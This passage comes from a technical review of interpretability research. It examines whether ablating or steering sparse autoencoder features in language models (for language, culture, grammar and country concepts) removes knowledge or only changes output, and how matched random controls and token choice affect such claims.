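One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean strength of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai and close to zero on the rest. Its score for Chinese is high, at about 16.5 − 1.1 = 15.4, even though the feature is more than a quarter as strong on Japanese. Because the score subtracts an average over the other languages, a feature can score high for one language while also being active on another.

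The features they found also respond to context. Putting a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence made the Spanish features more active on that noun, and the features for its own language less active, than when the noun stood alone. This suggests that the features track which language the text is in, which a model would need to know to choose the language of its next word.

Deng, Wan and colleagues ablated the two highest-scoring features for a language at one layer by removing everything along their directions, as in the Minerva experiment. They measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln P(next token) over a real text. The loss rose much more on text in that language than on text in other languages.

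A higher cross-entropy loss on French text doesn't show whether a model has lost its knowledge of French or only its tendency to write it. Suppose an ablation cuts the total probability of French words from nearly 100% to 2% but leaves their proportions unchanged. The loss rises by ln 50, or about 3.9 per token, even though the model ranks the French words exactly as before. The loss would also rise if the model had lost its knowledge of French, because it would predict the wrong French words. One could separate the two cases by computing the loss among French words only, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If that loss stayed the same, the ablation would have changed the model's choice of language and not its knowledge of French.

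The two studies are therefore compatible. Deng, Wan and colleagues write that the features help control generation in the target language and that ablating them can cause a loss of language capabilities. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second.

They also found that, in some layers, ablating two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. An OR arrangement, in which either feature can partly replace the other, would produce this result. This is a reason to doubt that removing one French feature tests everything the model can do in French. The effect on Spanish was also large in some layers. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two Spanish features, so it wasn't specific to French.

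*LangFIR* (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, and ablation again raised the loss substantially only in the target language, generally by more in later layers. Ablating English features, however, changed almost nothing in most layers. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its information about English over many features. It is also possible that the model writes English by default, in which case no feature would need to switch it on.

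By the later layers, the model has already interpreted much of the text. An ablation there can't undo that processing at the same token, but it can still change which word the model predicts next. An ablation that acts mainly in later layers is therefore more likely to affect what the model writes than how it interprets the text.

Adding language features to the activations also changes the output language more than the content. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer switched the output language with up to 90% success. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, checked whether the answers stayed correct. They gave Llama 3.1 8B English passages with English questions and steered it towards German, Spanish or Chinese, with 100 questions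 for each. They compared this with simply asking for an answer in that language:

| | Steered: in target language | Of these, correct | Asked: in target language | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 71% | 36% | 75% |
| Spanish | 80% | 55% | 29% | 62% |
| Chinese | 82% | 58% | 20% | 65% |

The steered answers were slightly less accurate, but the 65% for Chinese is based on about 20 answers, so the difference could be due to chance. Steering changed the language of many answers without an obvious loss of facts.

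Their translation experiment shows how a score can exaggerate the damage to a model's abilities. When they steered the same model into French, 99% of its outputs were in French, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 22.6, compared with 44.0 under an ordinary instruction. The steered model had mostly translated the sentences correctly and then added meaningless text, which lowered the score.

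### Features for fourteen cultures

The case that ablation removes knowledge looks stronger in a study of culture. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) looks for features tied to 14 cultures in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The data contain 1,500 questions per country about values, norms and everyday life, such as which traditional sport is most famous there. The paper concludes that the features are necessary for cultural reasoning.

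They selected features with two scores. The first is the same difference ν, with cultures in place of languages. The second compares a feature's mean strength on questions that mention a culture with its strength on the same questions without that information:

Δ = μ(with culture) − μ(without culture)

A high Δ is meant to show that the feature responds to the culture rather than the topic of the question. But the example question, "What is the most famous traditional sport in <country>?", identifies the culture only by the country's name, so a feature for the word "Iran" would score high on both measures.

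The checks on wording have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each question five times and found that the top features overlapped more between paraphrases than between unrelated statements from different cultures. They take this as evidence that the features don't respond to particular keywords. But the paraphrases they print keep the country's name, and statements about other cultures presumably contain other names, so a feature that responds to the name would also pass this test.

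They also compared questions with fill-in-the-blank statements, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the total number of distinct features in both. In the last layers, the top five features for the same culture had a similarity of about 0.25, against less than 0.10 for different cultures. Two sets of five that share two features contain eight distinct features, giving 2/8 or 0.25, so roughly two of the top five features stayed the same when the format changed. That is far above chance in a dictionary of 32,768 features, but it falls short of the invariance the paper claims.

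Before about layer 19, the similarity was lower than for different cultures, so format mattered more than culture. The dictionary size matches the public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, so these results probably come from that model. Yet Zou and colleagues report that ablation damaged Llama most at layer 4. If both figures are for Llama, the most damaging ablation removed features that, by their own check, depended more on the prompt's format than on its culture.

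Their detailed ablation results are for Gemma 2 9B. Removing the top ten features at layer 23 lowered accuracy on multiple-choice culture questions from about 0.57 to 0.31, while removing ten random features had little effect. The example question has four options, so guessing would give 0.25. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

On this simple model, k falls from 0.43 to 0.08, which is nearly everything the model could do on these questions.

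Suppressed wording explains this drop less easily than it explains the French result. The answer options are lettered, so the model presumably only has to output "C", not "soccer". An edit that only made "soccer" harder to write should still let the model output "C".

However, the model might fail because it no longer has the information about which country the question concerns. In the example, the question is about the UK, and the options are ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling. Some of the wrong options look like answers for other countries, so a model without the country information would have to guess, even if it still stored the fact that soccer is popular in the UK. A simple comparison would be to delete the country's name from the question and leave the model unmodified. If accuracy fell to about 0.31 again, the ablation might only be hiding the name.

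Ablation may also damage the model more generally, including its ability to handle lettered options. Zou and colleagues write that the ablation selectively lowers performance on culture tasks, but their main comparison is between culture features and random features matched only in number, not between culture questions and other questions. Multiple-choice chemistry questions would test whether the model can still handle the format. Reporting results for each culture would also help, because an average can't show whether ablating the features for China spares questions about Greece.

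Their steering results are another reason for caution. Amplifying features for a culture while suppressing features tied to wrong answers raised average accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. For Iran, Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Steering with features unrelated to culture had much less effect. One direction per culture is unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the additional correct answers presumably came from knowledge that was already in the model but unused. Zou and colleagues themselves describe steering as a way to bring out latent cultural knowledge.

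If amplifying a feature makes a model use more of its knowledge of Iran, ablating the feature may make it use less. The feature would then be a cue for applying knowledge stored elsewhere. The experiments support the claim that Gemma needs these features to do well on these multiple-choice questions. They don't show that the features contain cultural knowledge, or that the model can't reason about a culture without them.

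### Bringing the answer back

An experimenter can also test for lost knowledge by removing whatever is blocking the right answer. If that answer returns, the model never lost the information. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) did this with false statements about social norms. For example, they told a model that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, although their reference source describes the opposite custom, and then asked what a host should do with a present.

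The models mostly followed the false statement. On 400 test scenarios, 18.0% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 14.2% from Gemma 3 12B agreed with the documented norm. The researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the false statement, so the models could not use them when answering. Agreement rose to 58.0% in Llama and 66.5% in Gemma. Agreement was 58.8% and 68.0% when the prompt never contained the statement, so blocking it restored almost all of the lost performance. Blocking the country's name or an equally long part of the situation's description didn't help.

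One false sentence in the prompt lowered Llama's score by about 41 points, which shows how far a score can fall while the model still has the knowledge. The ablation lowered Gemma 2 9B's score by less, 26 points, although the two tests use different questions and scoring. Because the Llama test changed the prompt rather than ablating features, it doesn't establish what the culture features contain.

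The same problem occurs in machine unlearning, which changes a model so that it forgets particular data or concepts. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that many methods appear to work mainly because the last-layer features no longer line up with the classifier that uses them. The features still distinguish the supposedly forgotten classes well. Simple fine-tuning can also bring back erased concepts. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests unlearning by checking whether a model's features can be restored without retraining it from scratch.

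The same idea would work for ablation. With the French feature still at zero, one could tell the model to answer in French, or begin its answer with a French sentence. If it then wrote fluent French, that would show that the ablation had changed its default and not its ability. A failure would be less informative, because the prompt might be too weak to overcome the edit.

### Asking about China in several forms

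The China ablation in Gemma 2 2B tested only free-form answers. The model named European capitals, which could mean it no longer had the information about which country the question concerned. But it might also name Madrid if the ablation left this information intact and suppressed every answer connected with China.

Suppressing "Beijing" alone could not have raised Madrid to 39%, but suppressing all Chinese answers together could have. If answers unrelated to China had 0.2% of the probability before the edit, including 0.08% for Madrid, blocking everything else would raise Madrid to 0.08/0.2, or 40%. Free answers alone can't show whether the ablation suppressed Chinese answers or removed the information about which country the question named. The second explanation still seems more likely, because the ablation began at the first layer, where the model had done little more than process the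 country's name.

The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation if the researcher asked for the same fact in four forms. "Chance" means the model does no better than guessing over many such questions.

| Form of the question | Can't tell which country is meant | Can't retrieve the fact | Avoids words about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer: "The capital of China is" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
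| Multiple choice, with a letter as the answer | Chance | Chance | Right |
| Recognition: "Beijing is the capital of China", true or false | Chance | Chance | Right |
| Reverse: "Beijing is the capital of" | Depends on the feature | Possibly right | Wrong |

Multiple-choice and recognition tests can reveal knowledge that the model no longer expresses in free answers. Half the statements in the recognition test must be false, such as "Lima is the capital of China", because otherwise a model that always answers "true" would get a perfect score. Asking about the country's currency and language in the same formats would again show whether the model lost its knowledge of the country or only a single fact about it.

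The reverse question helps determine whether the features represent China or only its name. If they respond only to the word "China", ablating them while the model reads "Beijing" should have no effect, so the model should still be able to retrieve the country. If they represent the country, they should also be active after "Beijing", and ablating them should make the model answer wrongly. But the model has to write "China" to answer, so a wrong answer could again result from avoiding the word. Letting the model answer with a letter from a lettered list of countries would reduce that problem. A right answer to the reverse question wouldn't prove that the model can still retrieve the fact from the country's name, because it may have learned the two directions separately.

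A further check is to ask the question in another language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) reports that knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible through others. The paper concerns unlearning, but ablating a China feature that responds to the English name could fail in the same way. If the edited model can't name China's capital in English but can in Spanish or Chinese, the ablation has blocked access to the fact through English without removing it.

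## Ablations compared with matched random features

A model that fails a question about China after an ablation might also have failed it after losing other features. A matched random control tests this by ablating the same number of other features, with activity similar to that of the targeted ones, on the same prompts. Deng and colleagues ran no such control for the country components in Gemma, and Zou and colleagues matched their random features to the culture features only in number.

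If the targeted ablation has a larger effect than the control, the choice of features mattered. The effect may still not be specific to the concept. Some features influence nearly everything a model writes, and a random draw from thousands will rarely include them.

### Features for ungrammatical sentences

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether ablating features had a larger effect than random ablation and whether that effect was specific. They looked for features that detect grammatical errors and make a model assign less probability to sentences containing those errors. They used BLiMP, which covers 13 grammatical phenomena with pairs of minimally different English sentences, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here".

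For each feature, they subtracted its average strength on the grammatical sentences from its average strength on the ungrammatical ones, then kept the features with the largest difference, 15 per layer in GPT-2. They ran every sentence through the model with the SAE in place under three conditions: no features changed, the selected features set to zero, and an equal number of random features set to zero. None of the runs adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the effect of omitting it largely cancels out when the runs are compared.

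The outcome is the sentence's log-likelihood L, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the features do lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences, removing them should raise it. Hardy and Padó set three criteria:

- Effect: the ablation raises L for ungrammatical sentences, and by more than the random ablation does.
- Stability: it changes L for grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 nats on average, and not significantly differently from the random ablation. A change of 0.05 nats alters a sentence's probability by about 5%.
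- Preference: it affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion and passed its statistical test in at least one of the four layers examined in each model.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Stability | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
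| Preference | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 is an example of the usual failure. The targeted ablation raised L by 0.263 for ungrammatical sentences and by 0.229 for grammatical ones, so the features lower the probability of both by nearly the same amount. Someone who tested only ungrammatical sentences would have missed this and reported an effect well beyond the control, because the random ablation lowered L by 0.021 for those sentences.

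Hardy and Padó conclude that the models contain information about violations but don't cleanly separate it from more general information about sentences. Removing a single feature instead of 15 mostly failed the stability criterion too, so the size of the set doesn't fully explain the failures. Hardy and Padó also consider that their score may pick the wrong features, that the SAEs may merge the right ones into others, or that the relevant features may lie in several layers.

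Their formula for the preference criterion makes the results look somewhat more negative than they are. It requires the ablated model to give ungrammatical sentences a higher L than grammatical ones. With L′ for the ablated model and ΔL for the change due to the ablation,

L′(bad) − L′(good) = [L(bad) − L(good)] + [ΔL(bad) − ΔL(good)]

Only the second bracket measures the ablation's effect. In GPT-2, at each phenomenon's best layer, the total is positive for eight phenomena, but for seven of those the first bracket was already positive before any ablation. For sentences with words like "himself", the first bracket is −3.8, so an ablation of this kind could hardly make the total positive.

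The second bracket alone is positive for 12 of the 13 phenomena, with values from 0.006 to 0.39. For the random ablations, it stays within about 0.01 of zero. The selected features therefore seem to respond somewhat more to violations, in addition to having a broader effect on sentence probability. Choosing the best layer for each phenomenon may have inflated these numbers a little.

The stability criterion has a different problem. With irregular word forms, the targeted ablation changed L for grammatical sentences by 0.016, less than the random ablation's 0.029, but it failed the criterion because the difference was statistically significant. It might have passed with fewer sentences. A better way to show that an edit leaves something alone is to set the largest tolerable change in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

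The random features also matched the targeted ones only in number. Only a small share of an SAE's features are active at any token, so 15 random features may be inactive through most of a short sentence, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. The targeted features had to be active to score highly. This control is therefore fairly easy to exceed, which may partly explain why the effect criterion held so widely.

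### Controls matched in activity

Hoang and colleagues used stricter controls in Gemma 2 2B. They studied features that help the model follow patterns in the prompt. In their copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed the sequence the first time. In their Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, and the model has to find one of the pairs among distractors and give its label.

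They selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples and across nearly all of its prompt templates. Then they ablated the whole set at that token, leaving the reconstruction error in place. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, using features with similar frequency and average strength. They used only prompts that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. The table shows two of their four tasks and two of their three types of SAE.

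| SAE and task | Features ablated | Accuracy after targeted ablation | Accuracy after random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% ± 4.0 |
| TopK, copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% ± 1.1 |
| ReLU, Word Content | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% ± 4.0 |
| ReLU, copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% ± 0.4 |

The fall to 18.4% shows that the model needs something in those nine features for most Word Content prompts. Removing nine similarly active features causes a drop of only about 6 points, so the result can't be explained by how many features were removed or by how often and how strongly they activate. The researchers removed all nine together, so some of them may not be necessary.

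The large gap doesn't show that the nine features are specific to Word Content. Hoang and colleagues report that 0.40 of the distinct features across the two TopK sets appear in both. With sets of nine and five, that means four shared features out of ten, so four of the five copying features are also Word Content features. These four may support a function common to both tasks, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the prompt, or something broader. The comparison includes no ordinary text or factual questions, so it doesn't show how broad their function is.

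The small gap for copying with the ReLU SAE supports only the much weaker claim that these five features contribute a little and the model rarely needs them. The model copied correctly in 95.7% of cases without them and in 98.3% without similar random features. This difference is probably real, because the random sets varied by only 0.4 points. But removing the random features also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 4.3 points for these five. The small gap doesn't mean that copying has no important features, because removing five TopK features did far more damage on the same task.

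The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁴, make these comparisons look more certain than 20 random sets allow. They come from comparing the targeted result with the average of the random sets, and such p-values shrink as the number of sets grows. A more relevant measure is how often a random set does as much damage as the targeted one. If none of the 20 does, the p-value from this count is 1/21, or about 0.05, the lowest that 20 sets can give.

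### A control task with no room to fall

Testing whether an ablation is specific requires a second task, and a poorly chosen one can make any ablation look specific. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) demonstrated this by ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and this model has 144 of them. The target task was copying a word from a repeated sequence, and the off-target task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

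GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0% of the sums. Because its accuracy on sums couldn't fall any further, even an edit that destroyed the model would appear to affect only copying.

The copying task has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. The right word had a mean log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44, which was almost always enough to rank first. An ablation could lower this probability considerably before accuracy changed. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer on both tasks.

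The study chose the five heads that did the most damage when ablated individually on 100 copying examples, then tested them on another 100. It compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads. The table gives the average drop in log-probability per ablated head, in nats. The arithmetic figures are the copying effect minus the published difference.

| | Copying | Arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
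| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| Random heads, average | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Ablating the selected heads harmed copying more than ablating any of the random sets (p = 0.001) or any of 1,000 further sets drawn from the same layers. But it also harmed arithmetic about two thirds as much as copying, far more than ablating random heads did, so the selected heads seem to matter to the model's output generally.

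The remaining difference of 0.139 is weak evidence for specificity, because 7.8% of the random sets produced one at least as large (p = 0.078). In a single rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was 0.492, compared with 0.023 for random heads (p = 0.001). This suggests that the procedure can detect specificity, although it didn't do so reliably in GPT-2 small.

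Measuring log-probability only partly solves the problem with using arithmetic as the off-target task. GPT-2 small gave the correct sums a probability of about 0.0006, so a further drop shows that the output changed, not that the model lost an ability to add. A better off-target task is one the model can do about as well as the target task.

The study also found an error in existing code for ablating a head. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. Its results barely correlated with those of the correct edit (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A matched control wouldn't reveal such an error if the same code runs both ablations. For an SAE feature, one can check directly that the activation changed by exactly −a·d at the intended tokens and nowhere else.

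### Features that predict wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions help separate a model's knowledge of an answer from its ability to write it, but they introduce other confounds. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers in Gemma 3 1B and 4B, using eight multiple-choice datasets. A feature might predict errors because it is active when the right answer is labelled C and the model is biased against choosing C. Ablating it could then correct some answers without changing the model's knowledge.

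They presented each question in three prompt templates and several answer orders, then gave each feature four scores for how much its activity depends on the correct letter, the template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the text. They converted each score to a percentile among the features in the same setting and rejected any feature with a percentile above 80.

They applied this screen to features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers. Of the 711 features it chose, 679 (95.5%) failed in every setting that used them. The threshold is strict, though, and many ordinary features would also fail. If the four percentiles were independent, an ordinary feature would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing in a given setting, so 59% would fail. The HalluSAE features still failed considerably more often.

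The HalluSAE features also predicted errors barely better than random active features did, scoring 0.775 against 0.761 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the random comparison, 0.775 might have looked like evidence that the search for error features had succeeded.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then ablated or amplified features that had passed the screen, one at a time. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus that of the strongest wrong one. Editing these features at the question and option tokens moved the margin by an average of 0.187 in either direction, compared with 0.146 for random features. After adjustment for edit size, feature frequency and several other differences, the gap fell from 0.041 to 0.021, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.048. At the option tokens alone, the screened features still had a somewhat larger effect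 than random ones.

Among questions the model had answered wrongly, 0.189% of edits to selected features led to the right answer, compared with 0.058% of edits to random features. These rates count each combination of feature and prompt up to five times, once per type of edit. When each combination counts once and the total includes prompts the model had already answered correctly, 14 of 8,256 combinations (0.17%) produced a correction for the selected features and 8 of 5,709 (0.14%) for the random ones. The selected features therefore corrected prompts at only a slightly higher rate, though their corrections occurred under more types of edit.

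Ablating random features at the last token of the prompt changed the margin more than ablating selected ones did (0.237 against 0.154). Ablating random features had a smaller effect at the question tokens (0.135), so a control needs to edit the same token positions as the targeted ablation.

The HalluSAE features moved the margin at the last token by 1.76, more than seven times as much as random features, without clearly correcting more answers. They were active on 58% of examples, while the random features were active on about 0.13%. The comparison used the same number of HalluSAE and screened features but didn't match how often they were active, so the large effect may be due more to the features being common than to any connection with errors. Hoang and colleagues designed their controls to avoid this problem.

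For a feature found on multiple-choice questions about China, the same screen would involve shuffling the options, changing the template, and checking that the feature's activity still depends on whether the question is about China.

### What counts as equally strong

Two sets of features can match in number, frequency and average strength, yet ablating them can change the activation by different amounts. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that matches the length of the removed vector by adding random features to the control set until ablating them all removes a vector about as long as the one removed by the targeted ablation.

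A control often can't match both the number of features removed and the length of the resulting change in the activation. Suppose a China feature has strength 50, and the available random features each have strength 5 and orthogonal directions. Removing n random features changes the activation by a vector of length 5√n, so it takes 100 of them to match the length of the change from removing the China feature. Removing 100 features may disturb the model in more ways than removing one, even if the two changes have the same length.

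Another option is to match the size of the change in the output, measured by KL divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the choice of what to match can change the conclusion. They calculated the strengths of a fixed group of features in two ways, using features related to whether a subject is singular or plural rather than random ones. With each set of strengths, they did interchange interventions between sentences that call for "is" and sentences that call for "are".

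The original intervention switched the model's preferred verb in 175 of 304 new tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Scaling the alternative intervention to the same length removed 11 of those switches and added one elsewhere. Scaling it to the same KL divergence instead made it agree with the original in all 304 tests. In a much smaller comparison with "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. The choice of method affected borderline answers, but most answers stayed the same.

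Matching random features to China's features by length shows whether removing China's features changes the answer more than an equally large edit in other directions. Matching by KL divergence on the China prompt can't show that China's features matter more, because both ablations are chosen to change the output by the same amount. It can still show whether the probability goes to other capitals or to punctuation marks.

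Even a control matched in length may have a weaker direct effect on the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which word it promotes directly. For 89% of the single-word features, the top word was the one the feature responds to, compared with 12% of the other features.

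A feature that responds to "China" is thus likely to promote the word "China" directly, while many random features have no such link to the word they respond to. If removing the "China" feature changes the output more than removing a random feature of equal length, the reason could be this direct link rather than any role in representing the country. Features for another country are a fairer comparison in this respect, because they probably have similar links to words.

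### Controls for a country feature

No single control covers all of these problems. The table gives a fuller experimental design for testing one or more features that supposedly represent China.

| Control | Confound it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited baseline with the same SAE treatment | Reconstruction error missing from only one run | Whether the error could supply the same information |
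| Random features matched in number, frequency, strength and position | Any similar ablation would change the answer | Features important to all output; a weaker link between random features and the output |
| Another country's features | Removing any country's features would change the answer | Suppression of particular words |
| Other relations of China, such as currency and language | Only one word or one fact has changed | Avoidance of everything Chinese; a feature for East Asia |
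| Unrelated questions in text that mentions China | General damage to the output | Damage limited to factual questions |
| Log-odds or log-probability of the right answer | Floors and ceilings in accuracy | What caused the change |
| Prompts not used to select the features | Features that scored well by chance | Clues shared by all prompts, such as the word "China" |

Some of these controls can succeed automatically. If a China feature is inactive on a prompt about Peru, subtracting its contribution changes nothing, and the model will still answer "Lima". This shows that the feature is selectively active, but not that removing it leaves the rest of the model's processing intact. Inactivity probably also explains some of the nearly perfect specificity of the country components in Gemma. In contrast, removing everything along a direction, as in the Minerva experiment, can affect how the model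 processes a prompt even when the concept doesn't come up.

A more demanding test of general damage uses text in which the China feature is active but the answer doesn't depend on China. For example, a prompt could say that Anna took three books to China and bought four more there, then ask how many she has in total. If the ablated model can no longer answer "seven", the ablation has damaged processing unrelated to China. The unedited model must do the sum reliably, or its accuracy will be too low for the test to reveal damage, as with arithmetic in GPT-2 small.

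The other country's features also have to be active. Ablating Japan's features on a prompt that names only China may change nothing, so the prompt should mention both countries before asking about one. The researcher can then ablate each country's features and ask about each country's capital. The invented numbers below show how much the log-odds of the right answer fall.

| Features ablated | Capital of China | Capital of Japan |
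|---|---|---|
| China's | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Japan's | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Matched random | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The useful quantity is the difference between the first two rows' differences:

(6.0 − 0.5) − (0.7 − 5.0) = 9.8

If removing China's features also did general damage that lowered both answers by 2, the first row would read 8.0 and 2.5, and the result would still be 9.8. If every edit did more damage to questions about China, both numbers in the first column would rise by the same amount, and the result would again stay the same. This calculation is also much better than the random control alone at distinguishing a feature for China from a general feature for places, because a general feature would lower both answers about equally and contribute almost nothing to the result.

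The calculation would give the same 9.8 if China's features only promoted "Beijing" and Japan's only promoted "Tokyo". The researcher should therefore repeat it with questions about currencies and languages, and with questions whose answers are letters or "true" and "false".

Keeping selection prompts separate from test prompts matters because dictionaries are so large. If none of 16,384 features has any real effect and the measured effects are random noise, the largest will still be about four standard deviations above the average. Random controls are picked without looking at their effects, so the selected feature would show a larger effect than they do on the prompts used to choose it. That advantage would disappear on new prompts. In Huang's study, heads ranked almost the same on both halves of the data, so chance selection was a small problem there. It could be a larger problem with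 thousands of features and a handful of questions.

Test prompts should also differ in kind from the prompts used to select the features. A researcher could select features on questions about capitals and test them on differently worded questions about currencies. Some test prompts should identify the country without naming it, so that a feature for the word "China" isn't mistaken for a feature for the country.

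The researcher also has to decide beforehand how to combine the results. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of SAEs in a particle physics model, fixes its rules in advance and calls a feature causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds that of matched controls and is specific to the target concept. Requiring all three, as Hardy and Padó also did, prevents a strong result on one criterion from making up for a failure on another.

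Claiming that the SAE has found a meaningful unit requires a control for the dictionary itself. The partly random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which did well on RAVEL, also scored within 0.001 to 0.07 of fully trained ones at predicting concepts from a few selected features. One could run the same search for China features in a partly random dictionary. If the features it finds pass the other controls equally well, the ablation still shows that the removed directions affect answers about China, but it gives no reason to think that training the dictionary isolated the concept.

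## How the choice of dictionary and token changes the measured effect

Even with good controls, the measured effect of an ablation depends on the token at which the researcher removes the feature. A feature for China may be active at dozens of tokens in a test corpus, and researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is strongest. Noël points out that this choice of token depends on the dictionary, because the dictionary's encoder computes the feature's strength. One dictionary's China feature might be strongest in a sentence about trade and another's in a sentence about the Ming dynasty. If the two ablations have different effects, the difference could come from the sentences rather than the features.

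Noël checked five published papers that ablate single features and found that only one states which token it used. That paper presents case studies at one hand-picked token.

### Six dictionaries from one starting point

To find out how much the token matters, Noël needed several dictionaries in which a given feature means the same thing. Separately trained SAEs learn partly different features, so Noël trained six SAEs from identical starting values for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and six more for Gemma 3 1B. One SAE in each group used standard settings. Each of the others differed in one way: a lower learning rate, half as many active features, a different order of the training text, or one of two limits on how far the feature directions could move.

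On a test corpus of 384 passages, two of these SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. The Gemma 2 2B figure is about four times the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where each feature is active. More text lowers agreement because it adds candidate tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536.

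Limited training may explain some of the disagreement, since these SAEs saw only 12 million tokens. Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which were trained on billions of tokens, agree more often. Noël matched features between six of them by direction and found that 30% to 48% of matched features had the same top token, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even among features with nearly identical directions, agreement reached only about 60%.

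Noël then measured each feature at up to six tokens in each SAE and divided the variation in the results into parts:

effect = average + feature + dictionary + (feature × dictionary) + token

The feature × dictionary part of the variance is large when ablating a feature has a large effect in one dictionary and a small effect in another, beyond any overall difference between the dictionaries. A researcher would normally take it to mean that the feature's effect depends on the dictionary. The table gives this part as a share of the total variance.

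| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each SAE at its own top tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| All SAEs at shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Shared tokens, alternative rule | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The first two rows use the same features, 93 in Gemma 2 2B and 53 in Gemma 3 1B, so only the tokens differ. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement in Gemma 2 2B came from measuring at different tokens. A zero means that the method could not detect any disagreement, though there may have been some.

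The rule for choosing shared tokens may itself have reduced the disagreement between SAEs, because it favours tokens where the feature is fairly strong in all six and so avoids those where they disagree most. Noël tested an alternative rule that draws on each SAE's own top tokens, as long as the feature is active there in all six. The alternative left the result for Gemma 2 2B unchanged but removed only about half of the disagreement in Gemma 3 1B. Both rules exclude features that are never active at the same token in all six SAEs. The first rule kept 55% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Gemma 3 1B.

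An earlier version of Noël's paper measured effects only at each SAE's own top tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël retracted that conclusion when it did not hold at shared tokens.

Disagreement between dictionaries was a small part of the variation. In the earlier measurements on Gemma 2 2B, the token accounted for 67.4% of the variance and the feature for 16.9%. Noël couldn't explain why the effect differed from token to token. The token's position in the text and the feature's strength there together explained only 0.5% of this variation.

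Much of the variation between tokens probably reflects real differences in the feature's effect, because the tokens come from different passages. Ablating a China feature, for example, should change the model's prediction more when the next token is "Beijing" than when it is a comma. The effect at one token is therefore a poor summary of what a feature does.

These results apply to ablation in two models of one family. Noël did not test interchange interventions. RAVEL's interventions take place at the city's name, so they don't depend on a dictionary's top token, but their scores could depend on the dictionary in other ways.

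### The size of the edit

Even with the same features and model, a comparison can change depending on whether it adjusts for the size of the edit. A feature that is very strong when active contributes a long vector, and removing a long vector usually changes the output more. In Noël's data, the typical length of the removed vector was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth.

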